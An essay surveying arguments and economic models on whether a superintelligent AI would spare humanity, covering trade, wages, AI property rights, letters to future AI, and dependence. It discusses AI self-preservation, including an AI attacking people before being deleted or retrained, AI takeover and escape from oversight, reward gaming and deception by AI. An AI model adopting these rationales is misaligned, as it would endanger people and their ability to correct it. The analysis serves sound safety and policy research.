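Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that people would have that power over a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would have to give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

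Yudkowsky doubts that people could trade with a superintelligence for the sunlight they need. He accepts comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. With trade, the more productive country gets what it wants in 25 hours of labour instead of 26, and the other in 45 instead of 50. But the arithmetic assumes that both countries go on existing. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded with the people who lived there, but often took their land instead because it could be worth more to them than the trade. Similarly, a superintelligence would have reason to leave people their sunlight for the sake of trade only if it got more from what they made with it than from using the sunlight itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be surprising. He does not say that keeping people alive would take much energy. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need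 about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which an AI that cared about them could easily spare.

A worker who owns the land, unlike one who has to buy food, can refuse to sell it, eat what it produces, and still earn up to 4 reports an hour. But an AI gains at most 3 reports by hiring the owner for an hour, since it pays at least 1 for work worth 4, and it gains 10 by taking the land. Unless the AI cares about the owner, hiring is better for it only if taking the land would also make it lose more than 7 reports.

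### Wages after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches being able to do every task. It divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do each. Either machines or people can do the tasks below a rising threshold, and only people can do those above it. Production needs every task, so people who do the last unautomated ones can be scarce and well paid. If there is a hardest task and the threshold passes it, an hour of labour becomes interchangeable with a unit of machinery and earns the same return, and wages collapse. Wages can fall sooner if automation happens faster than investment in machines. If there is no hardest task and enough very hard ones always remain, wages may rise forever.

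Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5. Output grew about ten times as fast as in a business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed on both timelines. A shortage of minerals or other materials made the outlook for wages worse. Wages could hold up if there were enough of what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. That is close to Altman's hope, but it requires people to stay in charge of which jobs are reserved. Smith thinks the model partly supports him, because wages fall a long way without reaching zero.

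Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a formula for where they stop:

wage = (output from a unit of compute) × (units of compute needed to replicate the worker)

In the example, replicating an hour of human cooking takes the AI 0.04 hours, and an AI-hour is worth 100 reports, so the wage is 4 reports, the same ceiling as before. Restrepo's economy keeps adding compute, but the ceiling doesn't rise with it, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

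Restrepo argues that if people and AI each specialised, as the theory of trade seems to recommend, the economy would produce ever more of what AI makes but only a fixed amount of what people make. Where growth depends on both, AI has to take up the human jobs as well. People may keep some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps crafts or live performance, but their pay stays below the cost of the compute that could replace them.

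Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. A wider economy that uses labour efficiently must therefore pay them at least that much. He grants that the argument fails if land or another resource is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. But he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he adds, wages and rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". However, a worker who owns no land might starve in that economy even as landowners grew rich.

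The title of Restrepo's paper refers to a different loss. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that nobody would miss them in the AGI world. People could still gain from trade, but without mutual dependence, threatening to withdraw from it would no longer give them the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson wanted to keep.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that all tasks take about the same amount of compute to automate. Seeing, walking and handling objects come easily to people but can take machines several orders of magnitude more compute than mathematics does. If essential physical work takes too much compute to automate, people could keep doing it for a long time and keep a share of income. They would keep that share indefinitely only if machines could never do the work or if compute stopped growing.

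### Why people do not trade with ants

Sceptics sometimes argue that AI would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe one answer, that an AGI could gain from trading with a small, weak partner because it would always have something better to do with its time. They suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of that answer. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gave another in her 2023 essay "We Don't Trade with Ants". She argued that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes or keeping other insects off crops, in exchange for very little food. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can explain a job to an ant or agree terms with it, whereas people and AI systems can already talk to each other.

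Grace's answer removes an important obstacle, but talking takes time. The AI in the example saves 2 minutes and 24 seconds by hiring a person to cook for an hour. If it spends longer than that giving instructions and checking the food, it will do better to cook for itself. Conversation also wouldn't protect an ants' nest on a building site. The builder would spare the nest only if he valued the ants' work more than the building. People living on land that an AI wanted could be in the same position.

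### Contracts and property for AI

Smith assumed that people would own AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries was that this arrangement would end. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) begin with AI systems that have their own goals. They note that the law now treats such a system as property. A company may delete or retrain it for pursuing the wrong goals, and the police and courts would back the company. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower people before they shut it down, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the choice with these payoffs, listing the human payoff first in each cell.

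| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. A contract not to attack would work no better, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

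Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back unless a court could enforce the deal. With enforcement, their model gives each side a payoff of 3 for keeping the bargain and at most 2 for breaking it. A successful surprise attack earns 5,000 but ends the game, while sales can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001. Contracts are of little use to an AI that cannot keep its earnings or sue those who damage it, so the proposal includes rights to own property and to bring claims for harm. It leaves out rights to reproduce, to self-improve and to privacy, which could let an AI gain power quickly or in secret.

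The figure of 1,667 is right only if a sale in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just mean more sales were needed, but with enough impatience no number of sales would be enough. If each sale is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the loss per sale is below 0.06 per cent. A loss that small is plausible with thousands of sales a day but hard to believe with one a year.

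A more serious problem is that the winner of an attack earns nothing afterwards in this model. If an AI that had defeated people could go on earning 2 a round by itself, trade would be only 1 a round better, and it would take more than 5,000 rounds to make up for the 5,000 that the AI gave up by not attacking. If the AI could earn 3 alone, trade would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in existing resources would keep the peace only until those resources had changed hands, and that after that human labour must stay valuable to AI. They rely on comparative advantage for this but, like Smith, accept an exception for an AI short of energy, which would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. They hope that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the limit again.

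Even very valuable trade does not guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein note that repeated trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack remains a stable outcome. With their payoffs, if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a one-in-ten chance is enough. They see legal rights partly as a public signal that humans intend to trade. As evidence that commerce reduces conflict, they cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they concern groups of people who could not replace each other with machines.

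The proposal covers only what Salib and Goldstein call moderate-power AI. They exclude low-power systems, which people can reliably control, and high-power ones, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and could overpower them at little risk. They write that rights make no difference in the high-power case because "we are dead either way". Mohseni cites a more hopeful view from Barnett, who argued in 2024 that an AI with no need of people also has less reason to harm them. Salib and Goldstein think the moderate range is wide, since only a very strong AI could win a war with few losses and have nothing to gain from trade.

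An AI could also use its earnings to grow out of that range, and people would then face a stronger opponent than the one they had made peace with. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest a rule against AI systems getting better at the tasks people still do best. Such a rule would keep people useful only as long as they could enforce it.

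Peace could also be worth little to the weaker side. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would then expect 40 per cent from fighting and should accept any peace that offers more. If the AI's chance of winning were 95 per cent, it would expect 76 per cent from war and people would expect 4 per cent. Both sides should then accept a peace that left people with 5 per cent of all resources, which could be far less than they had before AI. Mohseni's formal limit on exchange concerns this possibility that a bargain worth accepting could still be a bad one.

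### Living on property under a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argues that law could protect people even if their labour lost its value. In Mohseni's summary of his 2009 argument, the most important condition is that people and AI accept the same law, and people can then live on retirement income from what they own. Retired people already live this way among younger workers who may have no use for their labour. In the reports-and-meals example, this shared law would stop an AI from taking the owner's land, so the owner would be safe even if the value of an hour's work fell from 4 reports to nothing.

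Even if people had nothing to offer, AI systems might keep the law that protects them, probably because they would need it for dealing with one another. If they all relied on the same courts and property records, an AI that helped to rob people would weaken the rules that protected its own holdings. This would give people some protection, provided that AI systems could not easily write an exception for humans. People have often written such exceptions. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it could take their assets. This made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portugal, but the king and nobles could do little to stop the Inquisition.

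## Attempts to give AI a reason to keep people

Lovelock, Smith and Hanson each looked for a reason that an AI would already have for keeping people. Other writers suspect that a very capable AI may have no such reason, and want to give it one before it can do without people. Some have written letters to such an AI. Others propose treaties, ways to keep AI dependent on people, or training that would make it care about people or the living world.

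### Letters to a future AI

Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, collects about 40 arguments against exterminating humanity and addresses them to the AI itself. Alexey Turchin, who works for a foundation that promotes life extension, wrote the first version in 2017. His intended reader is a "Young AI", which is already more capable than people and is improving itself but is not yet a superintelligence. Its goal may have nothing to do with people, as in the usual example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Turchin appeals to that goal rather than trying to change it, arguing that the AI will end up with more paperclips if it treats people well.

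Some of Turchin's arguments are practical. People run the power stations, so an AI that killed everyone too early would shut down its own computers. By the time it could manage alone, he argues, people would probably be unable to destroy it, so it would have no need to kill them as a precaution. (It might still want their land and energy.) Other arguments are stranger. The AI might be in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats its makers, or it might one day meet aliens who would judge it by what it did to humanity. It might also find work for people, such as sorting rubbish.

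Turchin doesn't expect any one of these arguments to convince an AI. He hopes that many small chances of a large benefit will together outweigh a small loss. This reasoning follows Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. Turchin calls the message a last line of defence and estimates that it has around a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous AI safer.

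In 2023 James D. Miller, an economist, and three co-authors published a shorter letter, "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence". Chakrabarti (2025), a research student at Goldsmiths in London, revised it as an "Epistle to the Successor", asking AI to spare humanity and "the ecological conditions on Earth that allow humanity to survive". Lovelock expected machines to protect the biosphere because they would need it, but Chakrabarti asks them to protect it even if they don't. One reason given in the letter is that other AI systems might see this restraint as a sign that the AI respects property and is safe to trade with, which resembles Hanson's case for a shared law.

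### Keeping the option open

The most substantial argument in these letters is about irreversibility. An AI that spares people can still remove them later, but bringing them back after destroying them may take a lot of resources. A young AI should expect to learn a great deal, perhaps including a use for people that it can't yet foresee. Turchin therefore advises it to put off anything irreversible until it has finished improving itself and has explored the universe. Chakrabarti extends the argument to the whole biosphere. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to the baboons that some wolves leave alone, and suggests that the possibility of a future benefit might be enough to stop an AI from attacking.

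The argument can be put as a calculation. Let *k* be what it costs the AI to keep people, *p* the chance that it will later have a use for them, *V* the value of that use, and *R* the cost of bringing people back. An AI that has destroyed people and then finds a use for them either pays *R* or goes without *V*, whichever costs it less. It should therefore spare people if:

p × (the smaller of V and R) > k

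If *k* is 1 and *p* is one in a thousand, sparing people is worthwhile only if *V* and *R* are both above 1,000.

However, the AI can lower *R* by keeping good records. Turchin estimates that information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of very advanced computing material. If an archive of DNA and brain scans brought *R* down to 100, the AI in the example would do better to keep the archive and destroy the people. Turchin and Chakrabarti come close to conceding this in their letters. Turchin asks an AI that is set on killing people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. Chakrabarti asks it to make sure first that it could restore the Earth. The argument gives an AI a reason to protect its own options, but keeping eight billion people alive may take more resources than that requires.

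The option would also lose value over time. If an AI kept learning and still found no use for people, *p* would fall, and eventually keeping them would no longer be worthwhile. In the letter, Chakrabarti asks for little more than a delay, perhaps of several hundred years.

During that delay, people could also switch the AI off or build a rival. Turchin writes that sparing people requires no action from the AI, which can always change its mind, but what people do in the meantime could be irreversible for the AI too. He estimates that for a young AI, being switched off would be a billion times worse than going without the atoms in human bodies. He answers that an attempt at mass killing would provoke the resistance the AI feared, so it would be safer to cooperate until no human weapon could harm it. That is reasonable advice, but an AI that expected people to switch it off tomorrow might not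 be able to follow it.

### What sparing people would cost

Turchin asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on people. This is far more than he thinks their bare survival would cost. The International Space Station has a mass of tens of tons for each person aboard. Turchin assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons each, so that a station of about 100 billion tons could house everyone. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tons and makes up roughly half of the solid material that is easy to reach in the inner solar system. The station's share of that material would be:

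10¹¹ ÷ (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

That is less than one part in 100 billion. The millionth that Turchin asks for is about 100,000 times as much, and would support a good life as well as survival. The amount would also grow as the AI controlled more energy, so if it controlled a galaxy, people would get the energy of 100,000 stars.

Keeping people on a space station would not preserve the Earth. Turchin says preserving the whole planet would set an AI back more than any other choice in its early stages, because an AI rushing to surround the Sun with solar collectors could use the Earth's material. He still recommends sparing the planet, since asteroids may be easier to mine and the Earth may hold unique information. But by his figures, the planet makes up half of the available material, while a station would take almost none. An AI that accepted those figures could move everyone into space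 and take the Earth apart. This differs from Lovelock's argument, in which people survive because the machines have to keep the planet.

A low cost is also not a reason to pay it, as Yudkowsky pointed out about Bernard Arnault's $77. Turchin therefore needs some benefit to set against the cost, and he sets out the balance roughly like this:

value of keeping people = value of satisfying any simulation's owners + value of people's other uses + value of keeping any bargain with them − risk from people − value of their atoms and living space

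Turchin argues that the benefits to an AI of keeping people always outweigh the drawbacks, because people's atoms matter less and less as the AI expands. But his estimates of the benefits are guesses. He thinks it "safe to say" that people are worth 1 per cent of all the resources an AI could have, and he does not derive that figure from anything. The drawbacks are also greatest when the AI is young. He accepts that it might then want human bodies for fuel and building material, and people would still be able to fight back. His argument looks strongest for an AI that has already spread through space, but such an AI would have decided long before whether to keep people.

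### Replies to the letters

Many of the more speculative reasons for keeping people can also support the opposite conclusion. Some aliens might punish an AI for killing its makers, but others, possibly machines themselves, could admire it for breaking free. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation cannot tell whether the simulation's owners are testing it for kindness or for independence. Another writer had suggested that AI should behave well in case a benevolent superintelligence already rules the universe, and Turchin notes that this could go wrong if the AI concluded that a hostile one did. He answers the general objection by saying that keeping people would take few resources and that they would be impossible to replace, which returns to the irreversibility argument and the archive.

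Even good reasons to keep people may protect very few of them. When Turchin entered his message in a contest in 2017, Vladimir Slepnev replied that its arguments from humanity's intellectual value would save only "a handful of humans as lab rats". In the calculation above, *k* grows with the number of people the AI keeps, but *V* may hardly grow after the first few thousand. Turchin answered that a lab rat's life might feel like living in a beautiful and interesting simulation, which does not help the people the AI doesn't keep.

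Chakrabarti questions the motive for writing such letters at all. Living things will do almost anything to go on existing, and Chakrabarti admits that the letter may be another example of that bias. He even invites the AI to argue the other side. A biased author can still be right, but readers who know that the author started from the conclusion have good reason to discount the argument.

Writing to an AI that can be persuaded by text is also risky, because anyone else can write to it too. Turchin worried that hackers would send their own messages. He tried to prevent this by stating in his text that he might be the messenger of the simulation's owners and that all later "simulation prophets" would be fakes, but a hacker could make the same claim.

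### Yamakawa's plan for living with superintelligence

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, favors building a relationship with AI. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), he assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive, that people will not be able to control it as they wish, and that it will try to preserve itself. He proposes a field of research, Post-Singularity Symbiosis, on how people could survive in such a world while keeping as many of their present values as possible.

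Part of the research would examine how people could be valuable to a superintelligence. Yamakawa mentions human labour, human culture as a source for machine ethics, and records of human games like those that helped to train the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He suggests estimating the stage at which AI would no longer need people, and has separately studied what machines would need to survive alone. He also considers whether people could gain leverage by developing ways to attack a superintelligence, such as switches that set off electromagnetic pulses around the world, or by bluffing about having them. He warns that this could destroy trust, which is a serious drawback in a plan for partnership. An AI that believed the switches existed might behave better, or it might try to disable the people who controlled them before they could act.

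*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* turned the research proposal into a public campaign. Yamakawa announced it in June 2025 and asked people to sign a statement that humanity's most promising future is one in which people and AIs live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. Early signatories included a manga artist, a science-fiction writer, and Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2023 letter.

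A month later Yamakawa explained the plan at a meeting in Tokyo, which the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2025), in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, describes. The plan has four parts:

- research on how AI systems could form ethics of their own that are favourable to people
- an "AI immune system", in which AIs watch for and restrain other AIs that misbehave
- a Mutual Benefit Treaty, an international framework for joint defence by humans and AIs
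- human organisations that AIs trust, to help manage a transition from human leadership through shared leadership to government led by AI

It is fairly clear what people would get from the treaty, but less clear what AIs would get. Yamakawa thinks that people may destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or other technologies, and that friendly AIs could manage these dangers better than people can. When someone at the meeting asked "What can humans offer AIs?", Yamakawa answered that biological societies have become robust over a very long time, with plenty of redundancy, and that AIs could use them as a reference because they have no such history.

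That gives an AI little reason to keep people, since it could learn much of this from books and fossils and would then no longer need people to teach it. People would have more to offer if they could act as a backup, restarting the machines after a disaster that had disabled all of them at once. The AI would then need living people with the right skills, at least until it had built a better backup.

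Enforcement is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein's contracts rely on courts that can hold an AI to its word. Under Yamakawa's plan, AI eventually leads the government, so it would be enforcing its own promises as the stronger party. The immune system might help if AIs that favoured people were strong enough to restrain the others. Speakers at the Tokyo meeting hoped for many AIs with different values instead of a single ruler, and compared them to the "eight million gods" of Shinto. At a second meeting, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa said he wanted AI to recognise humanity as a valuable partner. Several independent AIs might make that more likely, but they could also agree to leave people out.

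One reader of the manifesto objected that people could coexist as equals with a superintelligence only if they had already worked out how to align or control it. Another replied that Yamakawa accepts that people could offer it only limited value, and that he wants to save some human flourishing even if control fails. His later work shifts the emphasis from what people can offer to what AI will come to value. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, look for conditions under which cooperative ethics would be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few AIs with different rules could not spread through a population that followed it. They describe such an ethics as a hope and say it is unclear whether real cooperation is possible with a partner that may be much more powerful. The research is still theoretical. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop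 in Singapore that tried to connect it with older, more formal work on machine ethics.

### Making AI depend on people

People might also arrange for AI to need them. They could keep sole control over copying, repairing and restarting AI systems, and use it to favour the ones that had treated people well. In a model of such an arrangement, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that helping people benefits an AI only while people can tell which systems have helped them and AI still depends on people to restore it.

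*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, gives a reason to doubt that such dependence would last. AI systems vary, they can pass on their features to copies and successors, and some spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that rely less on people. Suppose one kind of AI has to wait for a person's approval before each round of copying, while another kind does not and so grows 5 per cent more per round. If the independent kind starts as 1 system in 100, it will make up half the total after about 94 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 200.

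These systems could become independent of human approval without planning an escape, because a company whose AI waits for a signature may lose customers to one whose AI doesn't. Butler's steam engines would gain their independence in a similar way, because people liked the idea. Governments could prevent this by imposing the same delay on every company, but the rule would have to hold in every country, and anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

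Hendrycks is equally doubtful that AI would keep cooperating with people out of habit. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has favours to give, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Evolution can also favour kindness to relatives, but people are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and few would want an AI to treat them the way people treat cows. Hendrycks sees more promise in better incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and coalitions of cooperative AIs that restrain selfish ones. He thinks each has flaws and recommends using several together.

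Rewarding AI for looking after people can backfire. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that pulled a drowning child out of the Seine and received a steak. It went on rescuing children and earning steaks until people found that it was pushing the children in. An AI rewarded for each disaster it averted would have a similar reason to make sure there were always more to avert.

### Values that people and AI shape together

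An AI that cared about people for their own sake would not need a practical reason to keep them. Turchin sees the appeal of this, writing that kindness an AI shows only for practical reasons will stop when nobody is watching. Chakrabarti hopes the "Epistle" will end up in the data on which developers train AI, and Turchin considers something similar. If this worked, it would be through training, and the AI might come to favour people whether or not the letter's arguments were sound.

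Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, propose a much more deliberate way to make AI care. They argue that developers cannot keep imposing human values on a superintelligence from outside, because people will no longer understand its work well enough to correct it. Their plan keeps outside supervision, in which automated tools find where an AI's values depart from human ones and people make the final decisions. But it also aims to build AI that has a sense of itself, can work out what others think and feel, and responds with empathy. They model this on the evolution of morality in mammals, which began with care for offspring and spread to mates, relatives and larger groups.

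The "co-" in the title means that human values would change too, as people and AI worked out the values of a shared society together and kept revising them. This could be an improvement, since people have often been wrong about morality, but it makes success harder to recognise. In Mohseni's formula, an aligned AI gives weight to the human payoff. If the AI also helps decide what people want, it can raise that payoff by persuading them to be content with less. Human control over final decisions would be some protection if people could still tell when the AI had talked them into something.

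Zeng and colleagues want to build AI that understands what people believe and intend. They recognise that this understanding can make an AI better at deceiving people as well as helping them, and they cite evidence that language models can already create false beliefs in others. Because of this danger, they want supervision and empathy together.

Hendrycks doubts that people would be safe even with a sincerely moral AI. If it decided that morality meant producing as much happiness as possible, it might conclude that people take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that enjoyed life more. Zeng and colleagues want AI to put human well-being first, which would rule out replacing people, but an AI free to revise its values might also revise that priority.

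### Valuing the biosphere or just using it

Two other proposals extend an AI's concern to the living world. *Biospheric AI* (2024) argues that work on AI values has focused too narrowly on people, and that AI should consider the interests of the whole biosphere. Under the "Earth alignment" principle (2025), the development and use of AI should support a stable planet. The principle is mainly a guide for the people who build and deploy AI, so they could follow it today with systems that have no values of their own. It would protect the planet only while those people were in charge.

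An AI that valued the biosphere would behave differently from Lovelock's cyborgs, which only benefit from it. Suppose that an AI relies on forests to keep its surroundings cool and produces 10 units of whatever it wants. It could instead clear the forests and build cooling machines, which would raise its output to 12. Score the health of the forests as 10 if they stand and 0 if they are gone, and let β be the weight the AI gives to that health:

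AI's payoff = (1 − β) × (its own output) + β × (health of the forests)

The payoff is 10 with the forests standing, whatever β is, and 12 × (1 − β) with the machines. An AI that values the forests only for what they provide has a β of 0, so it clears them as soon as the machines are better. An AI whose β is above one sixth keeps them. If better machines could raise its output to 20, it would keep the forests only if β were above one half. Valuing the biosphere therefore makes an AI slower to replace it, but an AI that gives it a small weight might still do so for a large enough gain.

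The formula contains no term for people. An AI that cared only about forests might protect them from farmers and loggers, so people would be safe only if the AI also gave their welfare enough weight. Training an AI to value a healthy planet would protect the planet much better than hoping the AI will always need one. But it would protect people only if the trainers counted them as part of a healthy planet and the AI kept that understanding.

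## The case that mutual benefit ends when AI no longer needs people

If trade alone kept both people and AI better off, nobody would need to train AI to value people or forests. Several writers think trade will do that only while people supply something an AI needs and can't get on better terms elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much when a shop sells the same cookie for less. A superintelligence would likewise not trade sunlight for human labor if it could build workers that did the same work using less sunlight.

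Yudkowsky disagrees with people who say that a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues that an AI that didn't care about people would still lose a little by sparing them and would get nothing in return.

### Why governments and markets serve people now

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that a superintelligence takes over. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have mostly served people because they could not run without them. They use "alignment" to mean how far any system, including a government, gives people what they want, whether or not it cares about them. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because factories need workers and treasuries need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think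 this unplanned influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money by working and spend it. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and unless other income replaces those wages, firms lose much of their reason to make things for people.

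Governments would change too. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue. Such a government needs less from its citizens, so it can ignore them while it buys the loyalty of the army and the rich. AI could also replace the police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because even an oil state needs human soldiers, and no government has yet been able to do without people.

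Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks, from "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Relative disempowerment is compatible with mutualism as economists would measure it, since people could still be richer than they would have been without AI.

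The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. A country that kept people in their jobs instead might fall behind countries that replaced workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose several partial measures, such as limits on AI ownership of assets, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

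### Mohseni's model

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not specify how much AI must need people for people to stay better off. Mohseni answers that question with a model in which people and AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials there are. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s·x)

Here *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises steeply at first and then levels off, just as a second house is worth less to a family than the first. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their baseline, b_H, was 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.632. AI raises *s*, perhaps by improving farming and medicine. If *s* is 5, people reach 0.632 with a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 1/5 = 1. In general, x_h, the share that leaves people as well off as before AI, is 1/*s*.

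The AI's output depends on whether people get enough to keep their workforce and infrastructure going:

- if people get at least a share x̄, the AI produces κ × (1 − x)
- if people get less than x̄, it produces θ × κ × (1 − x)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) | 5 |
| x_h | share that leaves people as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
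| x̄ | share that keeps human workers and infrastructure going | 0.05 |
| κ (capability) | AI's output per unit of resources | 10 |
| θ (independence) | fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without people | varies |
| α (alignment) | weight the AI gives to the human payoff | 0 at first |

### What people can get by exchange alone

Suppose the AI cares nothing for people and would be half as productive without them, so θ is 0.5. It would produce 5 with all the resources and no human help. With human help it produces 10 × (1 − x), where x is people's share, and this is more than 5 as long as x is below a half. People need more than a fifth to beat their baseline, so any share between a fifth and a half leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

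Now let θ rise to 0.9. The AI could produce 9 alone, so it will give people less than a tenth of the resources. Even a full tenth would be worth only 0.39 to them, against the 0.63 they had before AI. The dividing line in this example is θ = 0.8. In general, exchange can leave both sides better off only if:

θ < 1 − (the larger of x_h and x̄)

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. If κ were 1,000 instead of 10, the AI would produce a hundred times more both with and without people, and the threshold would stay at 0.8. A very capable AI could be a good partner if it still needed people to mine its copper, while a mediocre one might not be if it could run its own mines. For this reason Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI depends on human labour, chips and power as well as how capable it is. Comparative advantage, as in Noah Smith's argument, means only that people add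 something to the AI's output, whereas this condition requires them to add more than a fifth of it.

Even below the line, people may not get a good deal. Mohseni weights Nash's bargaining rule by each side's bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience and speed. Suppose failed talks would leave people with half their former payoff, or 0.316. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need to offer them only slightly more than that, which takes less than 8 per cent of the resources. The same offer would work even if θ were 0 and the AI could produce nothing without people, because refusing would leave people with even less.

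Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. Without alignment, some share would have left both sides better off in 62 per cent of them, but people ended up above their baseline in only 37 per cent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show that an AI that needs people may still not give them a good share.

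Competition between AIs would help people up to a point. If two AIs bid for human help that only one can have, they will push the human share up to 1 − θ. That is half of everything when θ is 0.5 but only a twentieth when θ is 0.95.

People could also threaten to damage an AI that didn't need them. To get a fifth of the resources this way, they would have to threaten more than a fifth of the AI's full output. Destroying 5 units would remove half of that output at κ = 10 but a twentieth at κ = 100. The electromagnetic switches that Hiroshi Yamakawa considered would give people this kind of leverage. Mohseni doesn't count the result as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people had never existed.

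### How much an AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, an AI with α = 0 gains nothing by leaving resources to people. To restore their baseline, it has to give up κ × x_h of its own output, and people gain 0.632. An AI that gives the human payoff a weight of α will find this worthwhile only if:

α > κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + b_H)

With *s* = 5 and κ = 10, the right-hand side is 2 / 2.632, or about 0.76. This is the minimum α under any bargaining rule. An AI with all the bargaining power needs a higher α, because it stops giving up resources once the next small amount is worth more to it than the benefit to humans is.

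| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargaining rule | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The more the AI can do with a piece of land, the more it must care about people to leave the land to them. The individual figures depend on the choice of units, so Mohseni's claim is about the trend. He argues that in any fixed units, the required level of care approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, as long as its appetite keeps growing too.

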